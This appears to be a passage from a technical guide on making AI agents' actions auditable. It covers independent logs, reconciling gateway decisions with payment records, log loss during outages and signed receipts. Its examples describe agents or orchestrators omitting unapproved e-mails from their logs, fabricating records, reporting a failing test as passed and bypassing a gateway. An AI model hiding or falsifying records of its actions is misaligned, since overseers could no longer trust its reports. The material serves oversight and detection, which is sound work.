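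Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a firm that requires a person's approval before its agent e-mails an attachment outside the firm. The agent's log lists three such e-mails, and its signatures and hash chain are valid. But the mail gateway, which another team runs, delivered four from the agent's account.

The general argument compares two possible histories of the same month. In one, the agent sent three approved e-mails. In the other, it also sent a fourth, unapproved e-mail and left it out of its log. The log, its hashes and its signatures are identical in both cases, so anyone who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both. "Every e-mail had approval" would be wrong in the second case, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Giving an outside party a copy of the latest hash doesn't help, because that hash covers only the entries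 the agent wrote.

A claim that an agent sent no e-mail without approval is easier to disprove than to confirm. One e-mail without an approval disproves it, provided the log of approvals is complete. To confirm it, an auditor needs a record that the agent doesn't write and that would show any e-mail sent without approval. Zhao's proof assumes that this record is accurate, so the auditor has to check that too.

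### An experiment with 28 false records

Zhao cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*. They modified aider, a coding agent, so that its orchestrator wrote a false record during each run. In 14 runs the orchestrator left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. It also computed a hash chain over the record. The chain was valid in all 28 runs because the orchestrator falsified the record before computing the hashes.

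A separate process kept its own log of the traffic between the orchestrator and the model, and the researchers compared it with the orchestrator's record. Entries found only in the separate log had been omitted from the orchestrator's record, while entries found only in the orchestrator's record had been fabricated or changed. The comparison revealed all 28 false records.

The researchers call this their easiest test, since they knew in advance what was false. They also altered one entry in each of many other records and compared each record with the outside log:

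| Records | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five formats, with some exemptions written after the researchers had read the records | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three agents, with all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The second row is the better evidence because the result of the first test depends on exemptions added later. Without them, the rules would have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. All the runs were coding tasks that took at most seven minutes, so the rates may differ for other kinds of agent.

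Records can also be incomplete when nobody is trying to hide anything. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, it left tool calls out of its record in 19 of 28 unmodified runs. Those calls never ran, but an investigator would still want to know if an agent had attempted a forbidden one.

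Reading the record more carefully is a poor substitute for a second log. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records as altered, but also 5% of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones.

What the second log covers also matters. In another experiment, the orchestrator reported a failing software test as passed, both to the model and in its own record, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. The researchers had also logged each process and its exit code, and this log exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed. For refunds, the equivalent is the payment service's own list of what it paid.

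### Coverage and fidelity

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define two measures for a log of actions. *Action coverage* is the share of relevant actions that have any record at all:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{relevant actions with a record}}{\text{relevant actions taken}}$$

*Record fidelity* is the average share of the necessary fields that the log preserves for each recorded action.

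Suppose the payment service pays 360 refunds in an hour, and the gateway has full records of 351 and nothing about the other nine. Fidelity is 100%, but coverage is 97.5%. If the gateway instead records all 360 but saves only the tool's name and the time, two of the eight fields an auditor needs, coverage rises to 100% but fidelity falls to 25%, and nobody can tell from the log which orders the agents refunded.

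A high average fidelity can be misleading. If the log preserves seven of the eight fields, fidelity is 87.5%, but if the missing field is the amount, nobody can check from the log whether any refund exceeded the price. Nian and colleagues prove that leaving out any required field makes a policy undecidable, however many events the log contains. A company should therefore list the fields each policy needs and check that all of them are present.

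*Audit completeness* combines the two measures into the share of actions taken that have a usable record. If nine of the 351 refund records lack the amount, 342 of the 360 refunds have a usable record, so audit completeness is 95%.

### What a decision record should contain

For a $40 refund, the record could look like this:

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Call ID | `c-88412` | Matching the decision to the payment |
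| Time and sequence number | 12:05:09, number 70,311 | Finding gaps in the log |
| Agent and task | `support-17`, task `t-301` | Finding everything the agent did |
| Tool and final arguments | `issue_refund`, A1009, $40 | Checking the amount after any rewrite |
| Policy version | Revision 42 | Finding the rules that applied |
| Policy age | 38 seconds since the last successful check for updates | Finding decisions made under old rules |
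| Facts used | Paid $40, no earlier refund | Repeating the decision later |
| Answer and reason | Allow, amount within price | Explaining the decision |
| How the answer arose | Normal check | Finding calls that passed because the check failed open |
| Approval, if any | None needed | Checking who approved which arguments |
| Outcome | Paid, with the payment's number | Confirming what happened |

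According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, an OPA record already includes a unique decision ID, the time, the input, the result and the revision of each policy bundle. The documented fields don't show how old the policy was or whether OPA had lost contact with the bundle server before the decision, so the company should also record the time of the last successful poll.

If the decision service is down and the gateway lets a call through, OPA never receives the call, so only the gateway can record that the check failed open. The gateway should use a separate value for this, because an ordinary "allow" would make an unchecked refund look like an approved one. The same field can show that a sidecar used its last known policy during an outage.

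To repeat a decision later, an engineer needs the facts behind it. OPA can log the results of lookups made during policy evaluation, such as a request to the order database. But if these results make a record too large for the upload limit, OPA drops them and tries again.

Full records also create a second copy of customers' data. OPA can erase or replace chosen fields before uploading a record, and it lists the fields it changed. HashiCorp Vault, which stores passwords and keys for other software, uses keyed hashes instead. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, an investigator who suspects a particular value can hash it and look for a match. Vault hashes only text by default, so a card number sent as a JSON number would stay readable.

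OPA's operators can also write rules that keep certain decisions, such as every permitted read, out of the log. That saves space, but anyone who later looks for missing records has to know about those rules.

### Who writes the record, and when

Each possible location for the check gives access to different information:

| Placement | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hook in the agent's process | The conversation, the arguments and the result | Calls that skip the hook, or anything a compromised agent deletes |
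| Sidecar | Arguments and decisions, and results that pass through it | The conversation, and calls by another route |
| Gateway | The same for many agents, including calls that failed open | The conversation, and calls by another route |
| Central service | The question, the answer and the policy version | Whether the gateway obeyed, and calls made while the service was down |
| The tool's own server | Every action it carried out, whoever requested it | Calls that an earlier check stopped, and the reason for the request |

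The support company needs at least the gateway's record, which shows why each refund went ahead, and the payment service's record, which covers refunds that bypassed the gateway. The two records should have separate logins, so that someone who gains access to one can't edit both. A hook's record is useful for finding out why the model requested a refund, but it shouldn't be the only evidence.

A component can write its record before the action, after it, or both:

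| When the record is written | What a crash at the wrong moment leaves |
|---|---|
| Before the refund | A record of a refund that may never have happened |
| After the refund | A refund with no record |
| Before and after | An unfinished record that someone can look up in the payment service |

For refunds and e-mails, it is best to record both the decision and the outcome. The gateway saves the decision to disk, forwards the call, and then adds the outcome. If the outcome is missing, the company knows which refund or e-mail to investigate.

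AEGIS, a firewall for tool calls that some of the same researchers built, checks each call and produces signed, hash-chained records. Nian and colleagues report that it adds a median of 8.3 ms per call, which is an acceptable delay.

Vault also logs each request and its response as a matching pair. If it can't log the response, it doesn't send it to the caller. This works well for a password, because the caller never receives it, but it wouldn't be enough for a refund, because withholding the confirmation doesn't return the money. The system therefore has to record an action successfully before carrying it out.

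### When the log can't accept new entries

Decision points usually send their records to a *collector*, a server that stores logs from many machines. Suppose the collector is down for ten minutes. The support company produces 100 records a second of about 1 KB each, and the program that forwards them has a 32 MB buffer:

- Ten minutes of records: 100 × 600 = 60,000, or 60 MB
- Records that fit in the buffer: 32,000
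- Records lost: 60,000 − 32,000 = 28,000

If the forwarder drops the oldest records first, it keeps the last 5 minutes and 20 seconds of records and loses the 4 minutes and 40 seconds before that. On average, the missing records cover 26,600 reads, 1,372 e-mails and 28 refunds. The agents and the gateway work normally throughout, so people may not notice the loss until they need the records.

OPA can lose records in this way. When an upload fails, it puts the records back in the queue and tries again, waiting longer after each failure. According to Open Policy Agent's configuration reference, OPA drops old records once the buffer exceeds any size limit the operator has set. By default there is no size limit, so OPA would keep all 60 MB, but a much longer outage could use up the machine's memory. Operators can also limit how many records OPA buffers each second, and it drops any above that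 rate.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) can lose records even when the collector works, because records wait in memory between uploads. A sample configuration from OPA uploads them every 5 to 10 minutes. At 100 records a second, a crash could lose up to 60,000 of them.

Vault answers a request only if at least one of its *audit devices* (the places where it writes its log) can record it. With two devices, Vault keeps working if one returns an error and the other succeeds, so an auditor has to combine both logs to get the full record. But if a write to either device hangs, every request waits until that device recovers.

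Refusing to continue has its own dangers. A full disk can stop Vault completely, and HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* warns that administrators can't fix this by adding another device, because Vault can't process that request. They have to free some space. A record that is too long for the system log also blocks the request. The agent can write very long arguments, so the support company should watch for this too. The gateway can save the first part of a long argument and a hash of the whole.

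Even Vault's log is incomplete. Auditing is off until an administrator enables an audit device, and a few operations, including locking and unlocking Vault, never go through the audit system.

On Linux, the operator chooses what happens. man.cx's *auditd.conf* documents the settings for the operating system's audit log when its disk is full:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `ignore` or `syslog` | The audit program takes no action beyond a message in the system log |
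| `rotate` | It deletes the oldest logs to make room |
| `exec` | It runs a script that the operator supplies |
| `suspend` | It stops writing records while the machine keeps working |
| `single` | It restricts the machine to a single administrator |
| `halt` | It shuts the machine down |

The manual recommends `single` or `halt` where policy forbids any access without an audit trail. It also recommends keeping the log on a separate disk partition and sending an e-mail warning while there is still time to free space.

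The kernel has a separate setting for records it can't pass to the audit program, for example because too many are waiting. According to *auditctl(8)*, the default is to print a message, and "secure environments" will probably want a kernel panic, which stops the machine. According to ManKier's *audit_set_failure*, the silent setting makes the kernel skip the record and continue. A company that sets the disk option to `halt` but leaves the kernel on its default could still lose records under heavy load.

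The support company can avoid most of these choices by saving records to disk before sending them to the collector. A full day's records take 8.64 GB, so a ten-minute outage would lose nothing. Styra's *Decision Logs Configuration* describes a disk buffer as an option in the commercial version of OPA. That version's default memory buffer slows incoming requests when full.

If the disk itself fails, the gateway should hold e-mails and refunds until it can write records again. Otherwise, anyone able to fill the disk could make payments without a record. For reads, the sidecars could keep records in memory for a few minutes and then refuse further calls. Agents should still be able to hand a case to a person during the failure.

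E-mails and refunds should also have their own buffer, so that a flood of reads can't push their records out. At five records a second, a 32 MB buffer takes about 1 hour and 47 minutes to fill.

### Comparing the gateway's log with the payments

To find missing records, the company has to compare its decision log with the tools' own records. For refunds between noon and 1 p.m., the procedure is:

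1. Export every refund that the payment service paid for agents in that hour, with its call ID, order and amount.
2. Export the gateway's decisions for a slightly longer period, because a decision at 11:59:59 may lead to a payment at 12:00:01.
3. Match the two lists by call ID, then check that the order and amount agree. A decision to allow $40 doesn't cover a payment of $400.
4. List the payments without a matching "allow" and the "allow" decisions without a payment.

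With 351 matching decisions for 360 refunds, coverage is 97.5%, as before. The remaining nine refunds, worth about $360, each need an explanation. Either they bypassed the gateway or the gateway's records are missing:

| What the company finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gateway sent the refund, and its sequence numbers have a gap at that time | The log lost the record |
| The gateway sent the refund, and there is no gap | Part of the gateway's code allows calls without logging them |
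| The request came from another machine or program | The refund bypassed the gateway |
| Nobody recorded where the request came from | Undecidable without more evidence |

If a tool call bypassed the gateway, the company has to close that route with credentials and network rules. A branch of the gateway that doesn't log could be an error handler that fails open.

If the gateway loses the last 50 records before a crash, the sequence numbers won't show a gap because no later record exists. To help detect such a loss, the gateway can regularly send its latest sequence number to the payment service, which stores it separately.

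Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a separate fault and not reaching a verdict on the action. The fourth e-mail in his example could have gone out by a route the log doesn't cover, its entry could have been lost, or somebody else could have sent it from the agent's account. Giving each agent its own login would rule out the last possibility.

We can't assume that the missing 2.5% of records resemble the other 97.5%. If someone is hiding fraudulent refunds, the records of those refunds are probably among the missing ones.

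Checking each recorded decision against the payments is also useful. An "allow" without a payment may mean that the card company rejected the refund, that the gateway crashed before sending it, or that the record is false. A payment that matches a "deny" is more serious, because the refund went through despite the decision.

The company should run this comparison often, because an agent that bypasses the gateway can pay out $24,000 a minute, or $1.44 million between hourly comparisons. But if records arrive only every ten minutes, a comparison each minute would flag many refunds whose records are just late. The gateway should therefore send refund records immediately, even if it sends other records in batches.

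The same procedure works for e-mails, using the mail service's delivery log, and for reads, if the order database logs its queries. `run_script` may have no outside service to compare with. Dai and colleagues logged every process and file change from outside the agent, and the Linux audit log could do something similar. If a tool has no independent record, nobody can measure its coverage, and the company should say so instead of reporting 100%.

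### Receipts from the service that receives the call

When another company runs the tool, the support company may not have access to its logs. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the receiving service issue a signed receipt for each call. In his protocol, Sello, a refund through an outside payment company would work like this:

1. The agent presents an access token that includes its owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
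2. The payment company makes the refund or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a public log that accepts additions but not changes.
5. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

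The agent doesn't have the payment company's signing key, so it can't forge a receipt. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 ms and checking one took 0.28 ms, excluding network delays. Each receipt is 467 bytes plus a proof that it is in the log.

These receipts have several limits:

- **Some actions produce none.** If an agent deletes a local file or calls a service that doesn't take part, there is no receipt.
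- **The service can lie.** It could sign a false receipt, perhaps in collusion with the company that runs the agent.
- **Someone can withhold receipts.** If the log contains 20 matching receipts and its operator returns ten, all ten pass every check. Using several independent logs, or downloading a whole log and searching it, makes this harder to hide.
- **A receipt contains little detail.** The owner needs the original arguments to find out what a hash refers to, so receipts supplement the gateway's records and can't replace them.
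- **Nobody issues them yet.** Figuera put adoption at zero in May 2026 and notes that services have little reason to start.

The support company doesn't need Sello for its own payment service, because it can already compare the two logs. It can ask outside vendors for a regular export of transactions that includes the company's call IDs.

Model providers may already store their own copies of model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the outside log exactly. These copies can confirm which tool calls a model requested, but not whether the tools ran.

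### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Some companies will also have a legal duty to keep logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow "automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. This was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems:

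- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services;
- **2 August 2028** for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

The amendment itself took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what it is used for. An agent that refunds online orders probably doesn't count as high-risk, but one that helps decide who gets a job might.

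Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could therefore have automatic logs and still be unable to show that every refund had a matching decision. More detailed standards are being developed. As of September 2026, the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was a final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.
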